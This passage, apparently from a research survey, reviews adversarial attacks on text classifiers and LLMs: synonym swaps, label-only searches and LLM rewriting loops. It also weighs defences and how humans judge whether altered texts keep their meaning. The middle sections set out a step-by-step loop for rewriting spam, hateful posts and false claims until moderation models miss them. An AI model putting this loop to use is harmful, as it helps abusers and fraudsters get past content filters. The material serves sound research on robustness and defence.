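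Newer language models can also supply the synonyms. *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats* (Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara, 2025) still ranks words before replacing them, but it uses explanation tools, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. Six small LLMs then suggest replacements. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two smallest, scored best on a measure that rewards flipped labels and penalises changed words, but its texts were less similar to the originals than average. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the meaning best and scored worst. Some of the smaller model's advantage may therefore come from replacements that were not really synonyms. The attacks targeted BERT and two classifiers of similar age.

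The search method matters as well as the choice of words. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (June 2026) describes GAversary, which keeps a population of edited texts instead of improving a single one. It combines the replacements from two promising texts into a new text. It then picks a random position, lists words that fit the context there, inserts the one that moves the classifier furthest towards a wrong label, and repeats. This makes it less likely than a greedy search to get stuck. The table shows its results against a BERT classifier that labelled 84% of unaltered film reviews correctly.

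| Attack | Robust accuracy | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 60% | 12% | 18 |
| BAE | 36% | 14% | 63 |
| GAversary | 20% | 21% | 133 |

A2T needs few queries because it ranks words with gradients. GAversary did the most damage, but it also changed the most words and made the most queries, so its population search can't account for all of the damage. GAversary needs the target model's scores, and it was not tested in the study on any model larger than BERT.

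### When only the label is visible

With label feedback, step 2 of the algorithm stops working, because deleting a single word from the original rarely changes the label.

The usual solution is to replace words with random synonyms until the label flips, then work back towards the original text. The first step may take many replacements and leave a clumsy text. Suppose the visitor has changed the label to "favourable" by replacing nine of the 20 words. The visitor restores one original word, submits the text again, and puts the replacement back only if the label returns to "unfavourable". Nine such queries might leave four changed words, and the visitor can then look for closer synonyms for those four. Each query is useful because the text is now near the boundary between the two labels, where changing one word can change the label.

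Most attacks of this kind are greedy on the way back, just as TextFooler is on the way out. LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, allows the search to revisit earlier choices. It begins with the same random start, then repeatedly picks one of the changed positions and proposes a different synonym for it. If $z$ is the current text and $z'$ the proposal, LBA computes

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(z')\,g(z \mid z')}{\pi(z)\,g(z' \mid z)}\right)$$

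and is more likely to accept the proposal when $\alpha$ is high. The function $\pi$ estimates how promising a text is. It multiplies a measure of how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far by a quality score, half of which depends on reducing the number of changed words and the rest on similarity, grammar and fluency. The function $g$ uses similarity to the original to steer the moves. LBA submits only the proposals it accepts, so the poor ones mostly cost nothing.

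Guo and colleagues tested LBA on three prompted LLMs, with 50 queries for each short film review and 200 for each longer Yelp review.

| Target | Success on film reviews | Success on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 90% | 63% |
| Vicuna-7b | 97% | 75% |
| "GPT-4o" | 72% | 51% |

The quotation marks are needed because it is unclear which model produced the labels. The version name that Guo and colleagues give, which includes "mini-tts", belongs to a text-to-speech model. The success rates are also weak evidence about LBA itself, since Guo and colleagues report the same rate for the older label-only attacks they ran beside it, presumably because all of them share the random start that first flips the label. LBA's contribution is to keep the text closer to the original. In attacks on GPT-4o using film reviews, it changed 20% of the words, compared with 32–33% for the other attacks.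 Some of the successes are still doubtful, because when ten volunteers labelled short film reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT, they chose the original label only 70% of the time.

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, August 2026) is based on the observation that different attacks succeed on different texts. It runs three label-only attacks in a row. If the first fails, or produces a text that breaks the limits on editing, the second starts again from the original text with the remaining queries. Chen and colleagues used 100 film reviews and a BERT classifier to search the 210 possible ordered chains of three from seven attacks for one that succeeded often and changed few words. They then used the winning chain throughout. A chain of the three attacks that did best individually worked less well, because they tended to succeed on the same texts. On questions from Yahoo, it fooled a fine-tuned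 Qwen2.5 on 49.5% of texts, compared with 56.5% for OASIS.

Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per text, let the attacker change at most 10% of the words and required a similarity score of at least 0.9. The Qwen2.5 model, from 2024, was probably the small 1.5-billion-parameter version that the same group used in a related study.

| Target | Film reviews | News topics | Yahoo questions | Yelp reviews |
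|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 45% | 37% | 61% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 49% | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42% | 41% | 57% | 64% |

Fine-tuning helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two. Strict limits did not block every bad edit. One text that passed them begins "coldly are now two signs that", where "coldly" must have replaced "there". A reader can still work out the verdict on the film but would certainly notice the change.

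Label-only attacks can also start from the original text. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for a small set of words $S$ that holds the label in place. They keep the words in $S$, randomly alter the others to get texts $z$, and estimate

$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x)\big).$$

If $p_S$ is close to 1, the words in $S$ are enough to keep the label, so the attack targets them. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone fell short of the required level, but "great" and "character" together reached it. Scoring sets of words finds combinations that a word-by-word ranking would miss. Liang and colleagues report that, with a budget of 100 queries, their attack succeeded more often than seven earlier ones.

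An LLM can sometimes provide a substitute for the missing scores. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, prompted Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for several guesses at the label, then for a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest". They turned the answers into a rough probability and kept each synonym that lowered it. This method outperformed an earlier label-only attack, used fewer queries and kept the texts closer to the originals. But the attacker must control the prompt. The festival's visitor can't prompt the website's classifier for a confidence level, so could use the method only on a copy set up in a private account.

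### How far these edits work on large models

Success rates of 72% against one LLM and 49% against another don't show that the first is weaker, because success rates can also depend on the experiment's settings. Two experiments tested LeapAttack, an older label-only method, on small classifiers and short film reviews. Guo and colleagues reported a success rate of 95% against BERT with 150 queries, and Chen and colleagues reported 19% against DistilBERT with 1,000. The two models are closely related and Chen and colleagues allowed more queries, so most of the gap probably comes from the limits on editing. The successful texts in Guo and colleagues' experiment had 15% of their words changed on average, while Chen and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of the words in any text.

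A model can also look robust because it was tested with an attack that works poorly on it. With the same limits and the same 1,000 queries, TextHoaxer, which starts from a heavily altered text, fooled the prompted Qwen2.5 on only 12% of film reviews. LimeAttack, which first estimates how important each word is, fooled it on 47%, so a test with TextHoaxer alone would have made the model seem more robust than it was. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, TextHoaxer did better than LimeAttack, at 29% to 23%.

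An attack with a well-designed search may lose little by not seeing the model's scores. Against BERT, with 150 queries per film review, LBA succeeded on 95% of texts using labels alone, while TextFooler succeeded on 73% using scores. LBA also changed slightly fewer words. TextFooler is old, and a modern attack that uses scores might well beat both, but returning only labels clearly doesn't protect a small classifier.

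A better test of a large model is to give the attacker more information and see whether the edits still fail. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) did this with fine-tuned open models, using gradients to choose synonyms. On long film reviews, the attack succeeded 66% of the time against Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, but only 13.5% of the time against the first Llama with 7 billion. Size alone explains little of this difference, since the attack succeeded only 23% of the time against Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters. Within the OPT family, larger models were mostly harder to fool, though on short film reviews the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 125-million-parameter one. The attack changed about 8% of the words for Llama and 13% for T5, so a more persistent search might have narrowed the gap.

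The newest test with scores is *JevAdvBench*, in which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability, a choice from a list or a level on a scale instead of text. They used questions from areas such as customer support and content moderation. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered text led to a wrong answer in at least two of three submissions, and they used other LLMs to discard edits that had changed the correct answer.

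| Edit | Queries allowed | Attack success | Median queries for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters within words | 1,024 | 24.1% | 578 |
| Synonyms | 256 | 9.1% | 109 |

Paraphrasing a single segment of the text succeeded on 8.0% of the questions with 64 queries. Resubmitting unaltered questions produced wrong answers only 0.17% of the time, so random variation does not explain these successes. Most of them depended on the search, since a single proposed edit of these kinds, with no search, succeeded on 0.8% of a smaller sample.

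The attacker saw Jev's probabilities throughout, so missing feedback can't explain Jev's resistance to synonyms. This is the strongest sign that some recent models are hard to mislead with synonyms. But the attack's success rate on Jev can't be fairly compared with the much higher rates on Qwen2.5 or GPT-4o. The check for changed answers removed 31% of the synonym edits and 27% of the character edits, and neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included such a check in their success rates. Most of the reference answers also began as Jev's own stable answers, which other models then checked, so the test probably favours questions that Jev answers with high confidence. Character edits remain a weakness wherever an attacker can make hundreds of queries per text.

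Hu and colleagues then tested the same edits on eight open models of the same type, without searching again. The character edits fooled the models on 7–13% of questions and the synonym edits on 3–10%. These figures are minimums, because an attacker who searched against each model separately would find more edits that work.

Jev is a specialised product, and the evidence for newer general-purpose LLMs comes from random errors, which are weaker than edits found by a search. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to reasoning and multiple-choice questions. Replacing letters with neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by an average of 8.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.3 points for GPT-5.4 in its standard mode. The loss grew to 14.7 points when GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering. Each task had only 100 questions, so the difference between GPT-4o and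 GPT-5.4 in standard mode means little, but there is no sign that the newer model is less vulnerable. These tasks often depend on exact numbers and several steps, so a film review classifier might lose less accuracy.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) is closer to the festival's situation. It tested 41 open models on sorting users' requests by purpose, with no examples to learn from. Typing errors did more harm than missing punctuation or swapped neighbouring words, and the harm varied widely between models. An operator choosing by accuracy on clean text alone would have picked Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored highest at 71.8%, but typing errors lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

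## Having a language model rewrite the text

Synonym and spelling attacks leave most of a sentence unchanged. A paraphrase can change the wording, word order and length together, so an attacker has far more variants to choose from, and each can read as naturally as the original. Good paraphrases used to be difficult to produce automatically, but LLMs write them easily and can also use the classifier's response to decide what to change next.

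### From sentence templates to instructions

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. To make the training data, they took a collection of paired Czech and English sentences, machine-translated the Czech into English, and matched each translation with the English sentence already in the pair. A parser labelled the grammar of both. The network takes a sentence and a template, such as "prepositional phrase, comma, subject, verb phrase". For example, it changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A film review classifier labelled the original correctly and the paraphrase wrongly.

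With ten templates per sentence, at least one paraphrase misled the classifier on 41.8% of film review sentences. With ten ordinary back-translations, which mostly swapped words and kept the grammar, the figure was 20.2%. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the successful template paraphrases, and their labels matched the original 77% of the time, so the share of sentences with a genuine adversarial example was probably closer to a third. The paraphrasing network did not use the classifier's output, but Iyyer and colleagues suggested that future work could use it to choose the templates.

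An LLM that follows instructions needs no special training to rewrite text for an attack. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong et al., 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which prompts an LLM to write a text that the same LLM will misclassify. Each prompt contains the original text, its correct label and one of nine fixed instructions. Six call for small changes to characters or words, and the other three call for adding a meaningless username, paraphrasing the sentence or changing its syntax. The attack tries all nine and keeps the successful version closest to the original. Much of its success came from having nine attempts. Against GPT-3.5, the best single instruction succeeded on an average of 17% of texts across six test sets, and the nine together succeeded on 48%.

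Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, added feedback by showing an open model its earlier attempts, with the score a BERT hate-speech classifier gave each one, and asking for a better attempt, up to 50 times. They asked for small character changes, but one model, OpenChat 3.5, sometimes rewrote whole sentences. OpenChat 3.5 succeeded on 97% of texts with no limit on its changes and on 45% with a limit of ten edits per step. Some of its rewrites reversed the original meaning, and the procedure did not check for this.

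### The rewriting loop

Later attacks also check meaning. Suppose the visitor to the film festival's website has label feedback and starts again from "The plot is dull, the jokes are tired and the ending drags on long after the audience has stopped caring." A typical loop works as follows.

1. Submit the review and note the label.
2. Ask a language model why a classifier would choose that label.
3. Have a model turn the explanation into an instruction for rewriting this particular review.
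4. Have a model carry out the instruction.
5. Submit the rewrite to the classifier, and ask a checking model to score how well it keeps the original meaning.
6. Stop if the label has changed and the score is high enough. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with both results.

The explanation might highlight "dull", "tired" and "drags", which each name a fault. A rewrite could avoid all three words and still read as a bad review to a person: "By the time the credits rolled, the audience had long since left in spirit, and the plot and the jokes had gone on ahead."

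The loop changes many cues at once, so it doesn't have to test words one by one. Eight rounds take nine queries, including one for the original text, while many of the word-level searches take hundreds. The explanation in step 2 is only a guess, because the attacker can't see why the target chose its label. Bethany and colleagues ran a related loop against LLM-based fact-checking pipelines and succeeded on 20–40% of claims, compared with at most 3.9% for word-level attacks prepared on surrogate models.

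### Results on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues tested two versions of the loop on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified texts using only a prompt with no examples. The dynamic version follows all the steps above. The static version omits the explanation and the tailored instruction, so the rewriting model's only feedback is whether the label changed and whether the meaning was preserved. Each attack ran for up to eight rounds, and in the main experiment the target LLM also filled every other role.

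Each sample contained 100 texts, except the second spam collection, which had 300. All the texts belonged to the category that a filter should catch, and fact-checkers had given the false statements their worst rating. The table shows attack success rates.

| Texts | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
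| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

PromptAttack had a success rate of at most 1.15% on the same texts, even though Sultana and colleagues removed its usual limits on how far a text may change. They conclude that minor, unguided changes no longer mislead modern models. However, the tasks had changed as well as the models. Xu and colleagues used film reviews and pairs of sentences, which can be hard to label, while Sultana and colleagues used flagrant examples that GPT-4o labelled correctly 87–100% of the time.

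The dynamic attack probably did so much better than PromptAttack mainly because its rewriting model can change whatever made the text look like spam or abuse. Rewriting alone can't explain the difference, since PromptAttack's instructions also include paraphrasing. Feedback can't fully explain it either, because the dynamic attack already succeeded on a notable share of texts before any feedback.

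On GPT-4o, the dynamic attack cost an average of $0.070 per text and the static attack $0.015. At the success rates in the table, the dynamic attack cost about $0.07 to $0.15 per success. That is expensive for a spam message sent only once, but a spammer can spread the cost over thousands of copies.

An attacker may not know which model an application uses, so Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite and check the texts while Llama-3-70B classified them. Success rates ranged from 48% to 93%, close to GPT-4o's results against itself. On false statements the rate was 61%, compared with 100% when Llama also did the rewriting and checking. The rates therefore depend heavily on which model does those two steps.

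The successful rewrites also transferred well. Sultana and colleagues tested them on separate classifiers that other researchers had published, including a BERT model for toxic comments, and between 68% and 100% succeeded again. These were specialised classifiers, so the test provides little evidence about transfer from one LLM service to another.

### Rewrites that removed the offence

The original label may no longer fit some of the successful rewrites. Sultana and colleagues read the successful texts and found that many attacks on hateful and toxic content had made it less aggressive. In one tweet, for example, the rewrite replaced an insult with "this person". Spam rewrites often replaced the link, phone number or email address with a placeholder. Some rewrites of false statements added fictional details, and one changed a claim that a congressman was responsible for a government loan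 guarantee into a claim that he had supported it, which could be true even if the original claim is false.

The checking model accepted these changes, and Llama was particularly lenient. Many of the static attack's spam rewrites kept only fragments of the original, yet Llama scored them as similar, which helps to explain why the static attack did better than the dynamic one on spam with Llama. On hateful tweets, Llama gave its own rewrites an average similarity score of 7.7 out of 10. A standard tool for comparing sentences gave them an average of 0.10, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Sultana and colleagues distrust such tools, with some reason. The same tool gave a score of 0.82 to two sentences with opposite meanings, one about a complete success and the other about a complete failure. But that error makes different texts look similar, so it can't explain a score as low as 0.10.

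If $v$ is the share of successes that still deserve their original label, then

$$\text{valid success rate} = v \times \text{reported success rate}.$$

Sultana and colleagues did not estimate $v$. If it were one half for GPT-4o's hateful tweets, the 96.8% would fall to 48.4%. A stricter checker could have raised that figure, because it would have sent the softened rewrites back for another round, and some later attempts might have been valid.

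The effect on an application depends on what the rewrite removed from the text. If people can get past a hate-speech filter only by leaving out the hate, the filter has largely served its purpose. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer can put a missing link back by hand. But the classifier may have relied partly on that link, so restoring it could get the message labeled as spam again.

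Softening could also inflate the transfer results, because any accurate classifier will label a harmless text as harmless. The separate classifier also labelled every successful rewrite of a hateful tweet as not hateful, as one would expect if the rewrites were no longer hateful.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that largely avoids this problem. The target was a lie detector, built on a newer relative of BERT called ModernBERT, that labels accounts of personal events as truthful or deceptive. An account of an invented event is still deceptive when its wording is softened. Readers also judged that the LLM's rewrites followed from a summary of the story as realistically as the originals.

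Llama 3.3 was asked to rewrite deceptive accounts so that the detector would label them truthful, and it received the detector's label and confidence after each attempt. It succeeded on 53.8% of the accounts at the first attempt and on 90.6% within ten attempts. A single plain paraphrase, requested without any mention of lying, made 35.4% pass as truthful.

In the other direction, Llama made only 4.2% of truthful accounts look deceptive, while people given the same task did so for 52.2%. Llama's rewrites had more of the features of truthful accounts whether it was trying to make them look truthful or deceptive. A high success rate for one kind of error may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for the other. Sultana and colleagues tested only attempts to make harmful text look harmless, which may well be the easier direction for an LLM that tends to write politely.

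### Three defences against rewrites

Sultana and colleagues tried two ways of detecting the rewrites and one way of undoing them. One detector measures perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

Random characters and forced synonyms raise a text's perplexity, but LLMs write predictable text, which has low perplexity. With its threshold set to flag at most 1% of unaltered texts, a perplexity detector missed 91–100% of the dynamic attack's rewrites and 77–100% of the static attack's. A version that measured perplexity in windows of five tokens, to catch short odd passages, missed at least 97% of each attack's rewrites.

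For the other detector, they asked an LLM whether a text contained subtle manipulation. It missed 92–100% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged up to 32% of unaltered texts. When GPT-4o examined toxic comments from the dynamic attack, it flagged 26% of the unaltered comments and 4% of the rewritten ones. It was probably reacting to hostile language, and the rewrites contained less of it. An LLM given a similar prompt about prompt injections caught every injection without a false alarm.

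In the remaining defence, GPT-4o paraphrased each successful rewrite before the target classified it again. This restored the correct label for 14–40% of the spam but for at most 10% of the other texts. Sultana and colleagues explain that LLMs tend to tone down hostile text when they paraphrase it, which hides the evidence the classifier needs. Paraphrasing could therefore also make unaltered abuse harder to catch. Some of the low figures may also come from rewrites that were already harmless and so had no hostility for a paraphrase to restore.

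### Newer models and models that reason

Newer LLMs remain vulnerable to feedback-driven rewriting. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ran a twelve-round rewriting loop against LLMs moderating Chinese posts. It started with 5,002 posts that had evaded moderation on real platforms, sorted into 229 groups of similar posts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp developed one rewriting strategy for each group and kept a revision only if it improved a combined score for evading the moderator and keeping the harmful intent recognisable. The resulting texts got past GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 73% of the time, and past GLM 5.1 89% of the time. GPT-5.5 missed 47% of the abuse texts and 98% of the gambling and fraud texts.

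These figures are shares of all the posts, including any that the moderator would have missed without a rewrite, so they aren't strictly attack success rates. The check on harmful intent was fairly good. People agreed with it on 83.8% of a sample of the rewrites it accepted, but it also rejected some that they considered harmful. The strategies mixed rephrasing with tricks such as split characters and words that sound alike, so the results don't show how well rephrasing would work alone.

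No published study appears to have run a rewriting loop on the same model with and without reasoning before the answer. The closest evidence comes from *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), in which Hu, Sun and colleagues left the original text intact and added one sentence. The sentence is meant to be true but to give the model a poor reason to change its answer. In the festival's case, the added sentence might be that the reviewer had already seen two other films that day. The review would still contain the complaint, but a classifier could discount it.

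GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to ten such sentences for each text, and Hu and colleagues tested them separately on eighteen models. The two tasks were answering medical research questions from study abstracts and deciding whether a piece of code had a security flaw. At least one sentence overturned a correct answer 54.9% of the time on average for proprietary models and 80.0% for open ones. GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate model on the medical questions, switched to a wrong answer on 47.6% of them, or 26.8% when the attacker had to choose one sentence without feedback. LLM judges found invented facts in about 12% of the sentences that the ten-attempt attack added to medical texts.

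The open models' results on code are hard to interpret. Half of the code samples were flawed, and these models were right only 50–60% of the time before the attack, so many of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses that almost any change to the text could overturn. On the medical questions, which allow a better comparison, the attack succeeded more often against each of the five reasoning models than against its counterpart without reasoning training, by 5 to 28 percentage points. Phi-4-mini's reasoning version answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for the standard version, but the attack overturned 81% of the reasoning version's correct answers and only 58% of the standard version's.

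## Whether the altered text still means the same

An attack counts only if the text's correct label is unchanged. Only people can confirm this, but asking them is slow and expensive, so most studies rely on automatic measures. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how early attacks limited only visible changes, such as the number of edited characters, while later ones also use estimates of the change in meaning.

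### Automatic measures and how they fail

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Deleting "not" from the review "the film was not bad" reverses its verdict with an edit distance of 4, for three letters and a space. Changing "not bad" to "decent" keeps the verdict but has an edit distance of 7.

Cosine similarity compares whole sentences. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, produces $u$ for the original and $v$ for the altered text, and

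$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that similarity measured this way reflects mainly the topic and largely ignores negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. No minimum score could accept the harmless change and reject the reversal.

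BERTScore works token by token. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, using vectors that depend on context, and averages the similarities in each direction to get a precision $P$ and a recall $R$. The final score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose the four words that the two film reviews share each match at 0.95, and the best match for "not" is 0.60. Then $P = 0.95$, $R = (4 \times 0.95 + 0.60)/5 = 0.88$ and $F \approx 0.91$. The missing "not" reverses the verdict but barely lowers the score, and would lower it even less in a longer review. *From Insight to Exploit* warns that replacing an adjective with its antonym can also leave BERTScore misleadingly high.

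Researchers can instead ask an LLM whether two texts mean the same, or which label the altered text deserves. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label their altered texts, and also reported cosine similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors. An LLM would be unlikely to miss the missing "not", but it can be too lenient, as Llama was with its own softened rewrites of hateful tweets. The target model is a poor choice of labelling judge, because a text that misleads it during the attack will probably mislead it again when it judges. The check would then discard the valid adversarial examples and keep few others.

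### Four requirements that studies often merge

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial texts as normal in appearance, similar in meaning to the original and often imperceptible to people. These are different properties, and whether the correct label stays the same is a separate question. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that changing a single word can shift a sentence's meaning, readability and label.

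An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Changing "the film was dull" to "the film was badly acted" makes a different complaint, but the review is still unfavourable. An edit can also do the reverse. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label. Detectors of machine-written text have the same problem, because their labels depend on who wrote the words.

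An altered text can be fluent without keeping the original's meaning or label, as "the film was bad" would be if the original praised the film. A fluent text can also still arouse suspicion. Anyone who compares an altered text with its original can see the difference, so for text the useful test is whether a reader who sees only the altered version suspects anything. Morris and colleagues give the example "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the meaning of the original line but looks wrong in style. They add that suspicion depends on the setting, because a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

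### Readers' verdicts on the older attacks

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and another synonym attack, GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of edited texts. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

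In one apparent success, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's label switched from negative to positive. "Just memorable" could mean either "barely memorable" or "simply memorable", so it is hard to say that BERT was wrong.

Morris and colleagues then looked for automatic limits that would satisfy the raters. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. SNLI and MNLI are both collections of sentence pairs, and the crowd workers did not rate texts from either.

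| Texts | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The limit on swapped words caused most of the drop in attack success rates. Without it, the rates went back up to 53–87%. Some of the examples that met all the limits were clearly valid. One review advised people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" was enough to make BERT classify it as positive.

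Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because limits strict enough to bring the average rating up to 4 also block some good synonyms, and a rating below 4 does not mean that the label has changed. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested directly whether the label had changed. They had 378 adults judge more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks that had misled DistilBERT. The participants didn't see the original while labelling an altered text.

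People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the altered texts. For texts altered by BAE and CLARE, which choose words that fit the context, the figure was 55.4%. Even this overstates how often people could tell the correct label, because guessing between two labels is right half the time. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from that for the originals.

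TextFooler's edits therefore often change what a review means without changing whether it is favourable. If 85.9% of its successes on short film reviews are valid, its success rate falls only from 86.6% to about 74%, compared with 10.6% under the strict limits. The comparison is rough, because the two studies attacked different classifiers and Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled lightly and heavily edited texts about equally. Still, most of the drop that Morris and colleagues reported seems to come from requiring the same meaning instead of the same label. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not recalculate success rates, but across their nine attacks a reported rate of 90% would become about 65%, or 73% after allowing for the mistakes readers also make on original texts.

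The attacks did worse at escaping notice. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. The survey had told them to expect such texts, so an ordinary reader would probably be less suspicious. Participants were more suspicious of texts with more changed words, but no more likely to mislabel them. Capping the number of changed words may therefore make an attack harder to spot without making its examples more valid.

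### Human checks from 2025 and 2026

These results concern attacks from 2018 to 2021 on small classifiers. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) used four attacks from that period but had crowd workers rate their suspicion on a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote the text) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). In 3,715 ratings of film reviews, originals averaged 2.05 and altered texts 2.42. Workers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals.

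That is far less suspicion than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the two studies agree if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, which raises the figure for altered texts to 71%. But the same rule would also count 61% of the originals as suspicious, nearly three times the share in the earlier survey. The wording and scale of the question evidently have a large effect on the results. BERTScore, a similarity measure, had almost no correlation with suspicion (−0.09), so such measures can't replace asking people.

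A newer word-level attack rarely preserved meaning, according to human judges. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports that evaluators in a competition judged that only 7% of its altered texts kept the original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The attack uses a masked language model to choose replacements, which can produce antonyms, and it also deletes words. All the judged texts came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa model, so the result may not hold for easier targets.

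LLM rewrites seem to keep the meaning more often. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) collected 391 judgements on 282 rewritten scientific claims, and 81.8% of the judgements were that the meaning had not changed. For *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of detectors of machine-written text, three people checked 300 rewrites and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic. Staying on topic is a weak test of meaning, however, because a negated sentence is still on topic.

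Most of an attack's rewrites can also be valid even when most of its successful ones are not. Suppose the original label still fits 82 of 100 rewrites but is wrong for the other 18. A good classifier might mislabel 8 of the 82 and correctly give 14 of the 18 a new label. An evaluator who compares the classifier's answers with the original labels would count 22 successes, of which only 8, or 36%, are real. A better classifier makes fewer real errors, so invalid texts can make up a larger share of the apparent successes. This effect may have contributed to the poor result against the hardened RoBERTa.

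### Whether an attacker needs to hide the change

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that a change need not go unnoticed. A spammer wants a message to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't mind if readers notice the altered spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore treat small edits and good prose as less important than misleading the classifier, preserving the harmful message and using few queries.

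Their tests on toxic comments support judging attacks by whether the message survives. Three annotators scored 100 altered comments per attack from 0, if none of the harmful meaning was left, to 2, if all of it was. On one collection, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and BERT-Attack, which replaces them, had nearly equal success rates against BERT, at 56% and 57%. Readers would notice DeepWordBug's misspellings more easily, but it preserved much more of the meaning, averaging 1.45 at that setting while BERT-Attack averaged 0.35. An average of 0.35 means that at least 65% of BERT-Attack's texts scored zero.

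Tonni and colleagues reply that some attackers do have to avoid suspicion. A phishing email has to look plausible after it gets past the filter, and a planted review is useless if readers dismiss it as machine-made. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and would sacrifice naturalness only when it conflicts with the main goals. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about which applications to treat as typical.

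In attacks on a spam filter, preserving the correct label matters more than preserving the meaning. An advertisement that switches to a different sales pitch is still spam, but the recipient must be able to respond to the offer. Clumsy language loses the spammer some customers. Avoiding suspicion is essential only when the fraud depends on trust, as in phishing.

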